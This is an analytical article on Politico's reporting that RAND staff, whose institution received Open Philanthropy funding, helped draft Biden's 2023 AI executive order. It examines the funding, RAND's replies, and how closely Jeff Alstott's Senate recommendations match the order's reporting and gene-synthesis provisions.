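# Politico's Reporting on RAND's Role in Biden's 2023 AI Executive Order

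## RAND, its funder and the executive order

In December 2023, Politico journalist Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND Corporation staff had helped draft parts of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on artificial intelligence of 30 October 2023. RAND is a large American research institute that works mostly for the federal government. In 2023 it accepted more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members think advanced AI could cause human extinction. The article added to a debate over whether a small circle of donors and like-minded experts had steered federal AI policy, or whether RAND had only given the kind of help that officials routinely request from think tanks.

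### What RAND does for the government

RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, backed by the US Army Air Forces, and became an independent nonprofit organisation two years later. The name is short for "research and development". By its own account, RAND is best known for early work on computing, artificial intelligence and the internet, and for theories of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. It has also long worked outside defence, including on a large experiment that tested how charging patients part of the cost of care affects their health and how much care they use. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* put the staff at nearly 2,000 in 2023.

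RAND does much of its work for the government through four federally funded research and development centres. These are private bodies that do research for a government sponsor over many years, with the sponsor's funding but outside its chain of command. Three serve the Defense Department and the armed services, and the fourth serves the Department of Homeland Security. Federal procurement rules give such centres access to sensitive government data that ordinary contractors would not see. In exchange, the rules require them to work in the public interest and stay free of organisational conflicts of interest.

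Agencies turn to these centres for analysis that they lack the staff, time or detachment to do themselves. RAND's examples are streamlining equipment purchases, keeping forces ready and assessing future risks. Some of the work is classified. RAND also says it does not "advocate for specific policies or political outcomes", but the dispute over the executive order cast some doubt on that description. According to RAND, requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its choice of research topics. A private donor can therefore influence which questions RAND studies, even without influencing the answers.

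RAND uses philanthropic money to study questions that may be too big, too complex or too new for a client to pay for. Some of the money also supports RAND's graduate school, which trains people for careers in public policy.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find out, through evidence and argument, how a given amount of money or effort can help others most, and to act on the answer. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford and donors who wanted to compare charities by results. Its followers support causes ranging from malaria prevention to better conditions for farm animals. Some give priority to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They reason that the future could contain a very large number of people, so even a small reduction in the chance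 of losing that future would matter a great deal. They tend to worry most about advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of work of this kind. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of them, so the same gift can appear in both organisations' records. Open Philanthropy also funds much work unrelated to AI, including global health and scientific research. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, its entry for one of the 2023 gifts, lists that gift under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", a programme within its work on global catastrophes, which also covers biosecurity and forecasting.

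### Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott

Jason Matheny became RAND's president and chief executive in July 2022. RAND's *Jason Matheny*, a staff profile from March 2023, lists a doctorate in applied economics, degrees in public health, business and art history, and early jobs at places including Oxford University, the World Bank and the Center for Biosecurity. Matheny then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence services, and became its director. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He was later the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

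From there he moved to the Biden White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. According to ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence research, Matheny was deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, coordinated technology matters for the National Security Council, and held the rank of deputy assistant to the president. He left for RAND fifteen months before Biden signed the order.

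Jeff Alstott's career resembles Matheny's. According to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott*, a biography from a Singapore conference on AI, Alstott managed research programmes at IARPA and later worked at the White House, as a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council and as an assistant director for "technology competition and risks" in the science office. At RAND he became founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center, which also studies technology competition and risks. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* lists a Cambridge doctorate on complex networks and published research on animal behaviour and computational neuroscience. At IARPA, his work covered artificial intelligence, biosecurity and forecasting.

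Both men had worked on AI and security in the two White House offices where an official drafting an AI order would naturally look for help. Officials would have had reason to consult them in 2023 even if Open Philanthropy had never funded RAND, so it is hard to infer influence from the funding alone.

Matheny was also affiliated with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had a direct interest in the order because it was among the few firms likely to build models large enough to fall under it. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which Anthropic published in September 2023, named Matheny as one of the trust's five initial trustees, whom the company's board had picked after a year-long search. Another was Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, an organisation that houses effective altruist projects. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and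 remove some directors, with the number rising to a majority within four years. Its purpose is to make the board answer to the public interest as well as to investors. Trustees have power over the company's governance, but the trust's rules are meant to keep them free of any financial stake in the company.

Accounts differ on when Matheny gave up his seat as an Anthropic trustee. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that he held it until the end of 2023, while a Senate letter from September 2024 described it as current. According to Anthropic's list of trustees, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Matheny stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. The Senate letter was therefore about nine months out of date. Matheny held the seat when Biden signed the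 order and left it in the same month that Politico published its article. Anthropic's statement doesn't give the day, so it is unclear whether he left before or after the article appeared.

### The gifts and RAND's accounts

Open Philanthropy made two gifts to RAND in 2023 through its AI programme, the first for $5.5 million in April. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Matheny could spend the money at his discretion, and he put it into a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers would need on emerging technology and security. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gift. The stated reasons included Matheny's record at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House.

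The second gift, of $10.5 million, came in October 2023, the same month as the order, and Matheny could again spend it at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists four uses: the same training programme, the same research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Neither record mentions the executive order or any other specific policy.

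RAND rarely has this kind of discretion over its funding. Under a normal RAND contract, the client specifies the work, the timetable and the final report. A gift that RAND's president can spend at his discretion allows RAND to choose the subject, hire people and start before any agency has asked. It also means that no one can tell from the records whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for any given hour of work on the executive order.

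The two gifts total $16 million, consistent with the "more than $15 million" reported in coverage of the affair. The same donors probably gave more. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $14 million gift for biosecurity research and training, again at Matheny's discretion, from a separate programme. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a compilation of tax filings, lists four payments from Good Ventures to RAND for 2023: $10.5 million, $10 million, $5.5 million and about $0.7 million. The $10 million may well be a first instalment of the biosecurity gift, though the filings label every payment "general support". These figures suggest that Good Ventures paid RAND nearly $27 million in 2023. The three gifts total $30 million if the whole biosecurity award is counted in that year.

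RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show total revenue of $501.7 million, including investment gains, for the financial year that ended on 30 September 2023. Contracts and grants brought in $396.3 million, and federal agencies supplied 88 per cent of the American part of that. $16 million is a little over 3 per cent of total revenue, and $30 million is about 6 per cent. The comparison is loose because the October gift fell in RAND's next financial year. The April gift alone was about 1 per cent of total revenue.

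So RAND did not depend on Open Philanthropy to stay open. But the comparison with total revenue understates what the money could do, because most of the $501.7 million was already tied to commissioned work. Charitable contributions are a better measure of the money that lets an institution set its own direction. RAND received $74.6 million in contributions that year, up from $14.8 million the year before, and $16 million equals about a fifth of the $74.6 million. Contributions without donor restrictions rose from $0.4 million to $32.4 million. RAND's accounts do not include the names of the donors behind that increase.

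The gifts continued after the controversy. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records $2.5 million in April 2024 for the training programme and the research fund. Another $5 million followed, apparently in July. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* shows that in August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $6 million more, which Matheny allocated to the centre Alstott had set up. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records a further $2.5 million in May 2025, split across the same four uses as the October 2023 gift.

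The latest known gift dates from September 2025. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, which copies entries from the funder's database, lists it as $10 million over three years for Canary, a RAND project that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The funder specified the project for this gift, whereas it had let Matheny choose how to use earlier ones. Gifts from the AI programme between April 2023 and September 2025 total $42 million. Of that, $26 million came after Biden signed the order, so it could not have played a part in the drafting.

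### Executive Order 14110

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot create new duties for private companies unless an existing statute gives the president that power. Executive Order 14110 directed dozens of agencies to act on AI in areas including civil rights, employment, immigration and the government's own use of the technology. Section 4, on safety and security, called for guidelines on red-team testing (deliberate attempts to make an AI system show dangerous or unwanted behaviour) and for measures on critical infrastructure, biological and other weapons, AI-generated media and models whose weights, the learned numbers that make a model run, are publicly available. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government about the powerful AI models they were building, the results of their safety tests and their large computing clusters. Biden based these requirements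 on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War. The act is best known for letting a president make manufacturers fill government orders first, but Biden used its separate power to demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. The order gave no official the authority to license a model or stop its release. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025.

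## What Politico reported and how RAND answered

Bordelon's article, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, appeared in mid-December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order. Bordelon reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial draft text and worked mainly on section 4. He also reported that the provisions closely matched Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that some RAND employees worried about effective altruism's effect on the institution's objectivity. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal, and much of it is not public.

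Nearly everything that later writers repeated about the drafting comes from this one article. The most detailed retelling is by a critic of RAND. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 to demand information about RAND's part in the order. Cruz was careless in places, for example calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI when its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But he footnoted his claims, and the notes on RAND's drafting lead back to Politico. His letter is a useful record of what Bordelon wrote, but it adds no independent evidence of who drafted what. Cruz probably had no documents of his own, since he quoted none. His first request was that RAND explain its role "in detail", and he also asked for the names of everyone there who had worked on the order before its publication.

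### Draft text for section 4

According to Cruz's summary, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. The scientist was Alstott, who was given that title in VentureBeat's December 2023 summary of the article. Section 4 contained the reporting requirements, the order's main demand on AI developers. Accounts of the article do not link RAND to the sections on civil rights, employment or immigration.

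The single quoted word "substantial" could describe several pages of finished legal text or a long memo from which officials took a few lines. Neither the drafts nor the officials' edits are public. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, but these concern Matheny's hiring of a colleague for the White House in 2021 and 2022 and do not cover the drafting.

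Without the drafts, other writers have exaggerated the claim. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) credited RAND with "drafting the final documents", which goes beyond anything Cruz attributed to Politico. The Daily Beast corrected *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, which had stated that RAND drafted the order, to say that RAND "helped consult and guide" it.

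RAND itself is the best source for the fact that its staff took part. Cruz, again citing Politico, told Matheny that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's help with the drafting days before Biden signed the order, though Cruz may have meant that the help came in those last days. Cruz did not say where Matheny had spoken or to whom. A claim has circulated that Politico had a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Remarks to staff at such a meeting would fit the date, but neither Cruz nor VentureBeat mentioned a recording, so the claim remains unconfirmed.

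A RAND spokesperson later described the work more modestly, saying, in Cruz's paraphrase, that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Those recommendations could have included substantial drafts, since a recommendation can take the form of proposed text. Only the drafts could show which description better reflects the scale of RAND's work.

### The match with the funder's priorities

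Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, summarised the third claim by writing that RAND had set out reporting requirements that nearly duplicated Open Philanthropy's "privacy priorities". "Privacy" is probably a mistake for "policy", because the requirements were not about privacy. Such mistakes are a good reason to use the weaker retellings only for an occasional quotation.

The evidence is a resemblance between what a funder wanted and what the order contained. A close resemblance would be worth knowing about, but it could have arisen without the money. Donors often choose people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner pointed out about Open Philanthropy's support for CSET, a similar case. Given their careers, Matheny and Alstott may well have recommended the same measures without the 2023 gifts, though the money could have helped RAND have answers ready.

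Showing that the funder changed the order would require more specific evidence, such as a provision that Open Philanthropy wanted, RAND proposed, and officials would otherwise have left out. No such provision appears in accounts of the article.

### Worries inside RAND

The fourth claim is the least documented publicly. The Daily Beast mentioned "accusations within the company" that RAND was pushing an effective altruist agenda, and tied them to the arrival of effective altruists in RAND's leadership. It gave no names or numbers, and no example of research that had suffered. Employees had reportedly taken their worries about RAND's objectivity to Politico. The later accounts don't make clear whether these employees also raised their worries with managers, or whether any of them worked on AI.

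Those details would change how much weight the claim deserves. A health researcher who disliked the publicity and an AI researcher who had watched a manager soften a finding could both appear in print as worried employees, but only the AI researcher would have witnessed a serious failure. The health researcher's complaint would be evidence about morale. Staff could also reasonably have worried about future pressure without having seen any misconduct, and Matheny's discretion over the gifts gave them some grounds for that.

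### Assistance, proposals and lobbying

People on both sides of the dispute have described RAND's work imprecisely. The facts look different depending on whether RAND was giving technical assistance, proposing policy without being asked, or lobbying.

Technical assistance is expert analysis or draft text that helps officials carry out aims they have already set. If the White House decides that developers of powerful AI models must report their safety tests, and asks RAND how to define the models the rule should cover, RAND's answer is technical assistance, even if officials copy it word for word.

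An unsolicited proposal starts outside government, when a think tank decides that developers should report their tests, works out a scheme and tries to interest officials in it. Think tanks do this all the time, usually in the open, through published papers and testimony to Congress.

Lobbying ordinarily means contacting officials on behalf of an employer or client to sway a decision. The legal definition is narrower. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers contacts with White House staff about executive orders, as well as contacts with Congress about bills, and requires registration above certain thresholds. It exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, so whether a contact legally counts as lobbying can also depend on who started the conversation and how precise the request was.

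In February 2024 Bordelon reported, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, that two groups with similar concerns about AI, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Bordelon called this an escalation in a contest previously fought largely through think tanks and congressional fellowships. Under his distinction between lobbying and think tank work, RAND's work on the order was not registered lobbying. Cruz did not accuse RAND of illegal lobbying over the order either, and the known facts would not support the charge.

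An anonymous AI researcher told Politico, according to Liberty Nation, that RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation". The researcher said RAND had been the first to recommend key provisions, when it should have been helping the administration pursue its own priorities. On this view, where the ideas came from matters much more than who wrote the text.

By that standard, the "substantial" drafts are weak evidence. Officials who know exactly what they want may still ask specialists to write it, especially when the subject is technical and a deadline is near. The spokesperson's milder description is more awkward for RAND, because making initial recommendations is what the researcher objected to. Cruz treated the phrase as an attempt to play down RAND's work, but by using it the spokesperson conceded much of the researcher's point, at least for the provisions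 it covers.

RAND's defence has to be that officials asked for the recommendations. That would be a good answer to the charge that RAND got involved uninvited, but how well it answers the researcher depends on what the officials asked. If they asked how much computing power should trigger a reporting duty, they had already chosen the duty and needed a number. If they asked what the president should do about catastrophic risks from AI, they left RAND to choose the policy as well as the details. Both would count as requests from policymakers, and the actual requests are not public.

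The phrase "influence operation" also suggests secrecy, because security experts commonly use it for covert campaigns by foreign governments. White House staff knew they were dealing with RAND and could rewrite or discard whatever it sent, but outsiders could not have learned of RAND's help from the text of the order. The most plausible reading of the reported facts is that officials asked for help and that RAND's help included its own policy ideas. Think tanks often do this, but "technical assistance" is too narrow a term for it.

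### RAND's replies in 2023 and 2024

When the article appeared, RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday defended the institution in general terms. DailyAI quoted him as saying that RAND exists to conduct "research and analysis on critical topics of the day" and to share the results and its expertise with policymakers. That is a fair description of RAND's work, but it would be equally true whether the White House or RAND had thought of the reporting requirements.

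Sella Nevo was more openly annoyed. He directed RAND's Meselson Center, a small group working on biological threats and emerging technologies, and told VentureBeat that the article had a "conspiratorial tone" and implied that RAND was doing something improper. He said RAND had given policymakers research and analysis for decades and added, "It is literally what we do." Nevo explained the personal connections by saying that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. This is a good reason not to treat every acquaintance as evidence of coordination, but it doesn't address the funding. Nevo's center was among the recipients of philanthropic gifts that included Open Philanthropy's.

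Nevo also denied that he or his centre had been directly involved in the order, or had even known about it. His denial has some support on one provision, which required developers of dual-use foundation models to tell the government who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them. Nevo was an author of a RAND report on protecting weights, but he said that provisions on securing them were already among the voluntary commitments the White House had announced months before the report came out. If so, the report can't have been the origin of those provisions, though other RAND staff could still have worked on the wording in the order.

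Nevo acknowledged that his centre's work might have indirectly influenced "other non-security parts" of the order, but didn't name them. He could speak only for his own centre. Alstott, the researcher Politico identified with the drafting, and Matheny were both Nevo's co-authors on the weights report. It is quite possible that Nevo knew nothing about the order while a co-author was helping to write it, because RAND has dozens of research centres and their staff needn't know what the others are sending to the White House.

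Another RAND researcher, the military sociologist Marek Posard, replied in an interview that VentureBeat published in January 2024. He said that neither effective altruism nor effective accelerationism, a rival movement that wants AI development to go faster, was "particularly helpful" to AI policy. He considered them the assumptions of a small group and thought policy should deal with problems that already exist. In the financial magazine *Barron's* the month before, he had similarly called such debates a distraction.

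Posard nevertheless defended his employer. He said RAND's "secret sauce" was the variety of its people's views, disciplines and backgrounds, and that anyone who tried to push an ideological agenda there would find that the place was "not set up to do that". His interview is decent evidence for part of this, because he dismissed effective altruism in public while RAND's leadership was under attack for belonging to the movement. That would have been unwise if RAND had a strict effective altruist line.

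But the concern about the order did not depend on everyone at RAND sharing an ideology. A few people in one centre could have supplied the drafts without sceptics elsewhere at RAND having any occasion to object. The variety of views that Posard praised would protect a piece of work only if people with other views reviewed it before it left RAND, and Posard did not claim that this had happened with the advice on the order.

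### Matheny's "no role"

RAND's most specific reply came almost two years after the order. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI* (2025) quoted a RAND spokesperson as saying Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. The spokesperson confirmed that RAND researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis to inform the EO" and said policymakers had requested it.

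By then Trump had rescinded the order, and RAND, which still depended on federal clients, had a reason to separate its president from a Biden policy. The spokesperson told Fox News that much of RAND's AI work now dealt with subjects in Trump's AI Action Plan, including secure data centres, energy and the testing of AI models. The spokesperson also said Matheny accepted that the new administration might see AI policy differently, and that he wanted to help it too. On effective altruism, RAND said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI, and that its researchers studied opportunities as well as dangers.

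Read literally, the claim that Matheny had no role is compatible with his 2023 acknowledgment of RAND's help. In Cruz's account, Matheny admitted that RAND had assisted the White House, but not that he had drafted anything himself. Politico attributed the drafts to Alstott and other RAND personnel. As head of RAND, Matheny could have known about the work and spoken about it without writing any of it.

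The denial is less convincing if it means Matheny had no responsibility for the work. He ran RAND, decided how to spend Open Philanthropy's gifts, and by Cruz's account knew of the assistance before Biden signed. He could have approved the project or discussed it with former White House colleagues without "crafting" the order in the spokesperson's sense, though no public evidence shows that he did either.

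RAND's two statements also differ on what its researchers contributed. In 2023, according to Cruz's paraphrase, RAND said they had made initial recommendations. In 2025, the spokesperson said they had provided expertise and analysis at policymakers' request. Both versions may be true, since officials can ask for recommendations, but the later one omits the recommendations, which the anonymous researcher had complained about.

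## RAND's proposals compared with the text of the order

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations for reducing the dangers of advanced AI. Ted Cruz later cited them as evidence of RAND's influence, writing in a letter to Matheny, posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, that the order "captures all six". In a footnote, Cruz invited readers to compare the testimony with the order, but he did not set out the comparison.

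Both documents are public, so anyone can check this claim, unlike most of what Politico reported about the drafting. Cruz overstated how closely they match. The order dealt with five of Alstott's six subjects, usually through a weaker measure than he wanted, and had no real counterpart to the sixth.

### The six recommendations

Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, argued that the government needed to oversee powerful AI at every stage, from chips to training to release. He warned that once a developer publishes a whole model online, "proliferation essentially cannot be stopped". He was especially worried about pandemics. He thought existing models could already help terrorists plan a biological attack, while the machines that make DNA to order were getting cheaper and more common. He gave these opinions as his own and not RAND's, though he noted that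 they built on earlier testimony by Matheny.

The table compares his requests with the official text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

| What Alstott asked for | What the order provided | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large computing clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced AI chips, must report them, secure them and verify the identity of anyone running a very large computation | Owners report the location and computing power of clusters above 10^20 operations per second. Planned rules make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Close on reporting. No security standard, and no checks on American customers |
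| Developers of powerful models, perhaps those above 10^26 operations, must maintain responsible security | Developers of models above 10^26 operations report how they protect them | Same threshold, weaker duty |
| Independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report the results of red-team testing | Weak. No independent assessment and no power to stop a release |
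| A safe harbour in which companies and government can share safety and security problems | No general provision. A programme on clinical errors comes nearest | No match |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must verify who their customers are | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers. Federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it | Partial |
| Sellers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, perhaps 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework covers screening of sequences, with technical standards and stress tests | Same aim, weaker duty, no set length |

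### Reporting without a power to stop

Alstott described a model trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations as several times larger than any yet made. The order used the same figure as a temporary threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which Alstott had not proposed.

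The reporting requirements applied to dual-use foundation models, the order's name for broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. The definition gave three examples of such threats: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to report the ownership and protection of model weights, any training they had planned or begun, and how they guarded that training against tampering. But the order set no minimum standard of protection, so a company with poor security could comply by reporting it accurately.

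The two documents differ most on testing. Alstott wanted a review like the one the Federal Aviation Administration conducts for rocket launches. Outside assessors would look at the risks before training began, test the model at regular intervals and review it again before release. The government could then hold up an unsafe model until the developer had fixed it. Answering questions at the hearing, he said officials could give a model "a green light or a red light" (transcript in Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

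Biden's order had no provision for stopping a model based on its test results. Companies were to report how their models performed in tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Until that guidance existed, they had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few other dangers, so a company that had run none had no results to send. The order left the question of mandatory testing for later. It asked the Department of Homeland Security to study the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to recommend rules for AI models, including possible requirements for safety evaluations.

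The order probably required reporting rather than licensing partly for legal reasons. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information from companies, but a general licensing system for AI models would almost certainly have needed a new law. The weaker wording therefore doesn't show that the White House rejected RAND's advice. A RAND researcher who understood the president's powers might also have drafted a reporting requirement and asked Congress for a licensing system.

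Alstott also wanted know-your-customer rules for anyone who used a large cluster for what might be a powerful training run. The order called for regulations that covered only foreign customers, including those who rented American computing through a foreign reseller. For these it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with threats from abroad. It also built on Executive Order 13984, signed by President Trump on 19 January 2021, which had already called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. On this point the order owed at least as much to Trump's earlier policy as to RAND's proposals.

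### The missing safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal protection for people who do something the government wants to encourage. Companies may hesitate to tell competitors or officials about a dangerous flaw in an AI model because disclosure could bring a lawsuit, a fine or an antitrust complaint. Alstott proposed an arrangement that would let companies and government tell each other about such flaws and work together on solutions.

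The order contained nothing of the kind for AI developers in general. The closest provision was in section 8, on health care, far from the part that Politico linked to RAND. It required the health department to set up a programme for recording clinical errors caused by AI and spreading advice on how to avoid them. The programme would work with Patient Safety Organizations, where hospitals can confidentially report mistakes under a 2005 law. This was a similar idea, but it would not have helped a developer who discovered that a chatbot could assist with a cyberattack.

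Two other provisions involved sharing information. One covered AI-related intellectual property theft, and the other created an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure. Neither offered developers protection for admitting a safety problem, so Cruz's claim about "all six" is wrong here even on a generous reading of "captures".

### Gene synthesis

The order came closer to Alstott's two recommendations on gene synthesis. Gene synthesis companies make DNA or RNA to a customer's specification. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a malicious buyer could try to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. Alstott wanted sellers to verify their customers and screen their orders. His suggested minimum length for screening, 50 base pairs (the "letters" of double-stranded DNA), would have made it harder to evade screening by ordering a sequence in short pieces.

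Section 4.4 required the White House science office to create a screening framework within 180 days. The office had to set criteria for identifying dangerous sequences, choose methods for checking sequences and customers, and establish how sellers should report suspicious activity. The standards agency would work with industry on technical specifications and the secure management of databases of dangerous sequences. Homeland Security would stress-test the screening and report on the results every year.

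The order's framework was to "encourage" sellers to screen, but agencies that fund life-science research had to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed it. Sellers would have had a strong commercial reason to comply, since American universities and institutes depend heavily on federal grants. A private buyer with no federal money could still use a supplier that did no screening. The order did not mention benchtop synthesisers, small machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, although the funding rule covered "manufacturers" as well as providers.

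### How large a cluster had to be

Alstott measured clusters in chips, while the order used operations per second. Nvidia rated its H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at about 10^15 operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic then common in training. Ten thousand of these chips would therefore have a theoretical speed of

10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations per second.

That is a tenth of the order's threshold of 10^20, which would have taken about 100,000 H100s to reach. The order did not specify a number format, and the chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 50,000 could have been enough. Either way, a cluster of the size Alstott gave as an example would have been much too small to require reporting.

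A cluster exactly at the order's threshold could have trained a reportable model quickly:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

This assumes that every chip runs at full theoretical speed throughout. Real training runs are slower, because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes fail. At 40 per cent of full speed, the run would take about 29 days. Alstott's 10,000 chips would need ten times as long, which is about 116 days at full speed or nine and a half months at 40 per cent.

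So a developer willing to train more slowly could have passed 10^26 operations on a cluster that nobody had to report, though the developer would still have had to report the model. A foreign customer who rented such a cluster could have avoided the planned cloud rule, because its temporary terms covered a training run only if it exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Alstott's version would have covered that customer.

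The tenfold difference also suggests that whoever chose the order's cluster threshold did not simply convert the number in Alstott's testimony. The testimony does not include the order's threshold of 10^23 for biological models or its requirement that a cluster's machines be linked at over 100 gigabits per second. RAND may have suggested these figures privately, but the public documents contain no evidence of it.

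### Earlier sources of the same ideas

Cruz would have had a stronger case if he had cited Matheny's testimony instead of Alstott's. On 22 June 2023, more than four months before the order, Matheny told the House Science Committee that companies should have to report very large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He gave as an example "those involving over 10 to the 26th operations", according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This reporting proposal is very close to the core of section 4.2, whereas Alstott attached the same number to a security requirement.

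Matheny also asked for risk assessments before developers trained very large models and red-team testing before they released them. He wanted the government to use its contracts with cloud companies to make them check all customers who trained large models, including American customers. The order's central idea could have come from Matheny even if he had "no role" in crafting it, as RAND later said, since any White House official could have read his testimony.

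Matheny's proposals became more specific over the spring. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) suggested on 8 March that the government consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware went and what people used it for. He also asked for more investment in biosecurity, but gave no threshold for AI models and did not mention gene synthesis. Matheny, RAND's president, was already interested in monitoring AI hardware before Open Philanthropy made its first 2023 gift in April. The detailed proposals came after the gift, but the timing alone can't show whether the money made a difference.

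In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who recommended that first gift, published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy. They included tracking advanced chips, licensing large clusters and the most powerful models, setting security requirements, and testing models with some independent auditing. He also suggested a narrow antitrust safe harbour for companies that cooperate on safety. Each of Alstott's four recommendations on AI is fairly similar to one of these ideas, which supports Politico's point that RAND and its funder wanted similar things.

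But the order left out the strongest of these shared ideas: licences, independent audits that could delay a model, and a safe harbour. If Open Philanthropy's priorities reached the White House through RAND, the order contained a much milder version of them.

Many others were proposing similar measures. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. The order's reporting requirements on test results and weight security can be read as a way to check whether companies were keeping those commitments. Also in July, a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a proposal for safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier AI, with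 licensing as a possible further step. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licensing.

Gene synthesis screening was even older. The federal health department had issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010, and the order told officials to draw on existing guidance where appropriate.

Even at Alstott's own hearing, some of his ideas were familiar before he spoke. Senator Mitt Romney opened by describing suggestions he had heard elsewhere, including tracking powerful chips and having experts test new AI models before release. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's transcript shows that Romney already knew the argument for tracking chips, though he wasn't sure it was realistic.

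Similarities between RAND's proposals and the order can't prove that RAND wrote those parts of it. Two people may take an idea from the same earlier source, or reach it separately because they face the same problem. The White House may also well have been drafting the order by 19 September, and Alstott, who knew people there, could have been recommending measures he had heard officials were considering.

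The 10^26 threshold is the best evidence of a specific link, because it is an exact number that RAND's president had proposed for the same purpose in June. But it was also an obvious choice, since outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at around 2 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who wanted a round number just beyond existing models would probably have picked 10^26. Together with RAND's admission that it made initial recommendations, the match makes RAND a likely source of the threshold, though it doesn't show who wrote that sentence of the order.

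### What became of the provisions

The reporting requirements took effect only in part. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It also proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers, but it had finalized neither rule when Biden left office. The companies' reports were confidential, so outsiders could not judge how useful they were.

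The gene synthesis provisions got further. The White House science office published its screening framework in April 2024. In a July 2024 letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, Cruz noted that the White House had declared in April that all the order's 180-day actions were complete. But the framework relied on research grant conditions that had yet to take effect. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace it.

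Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

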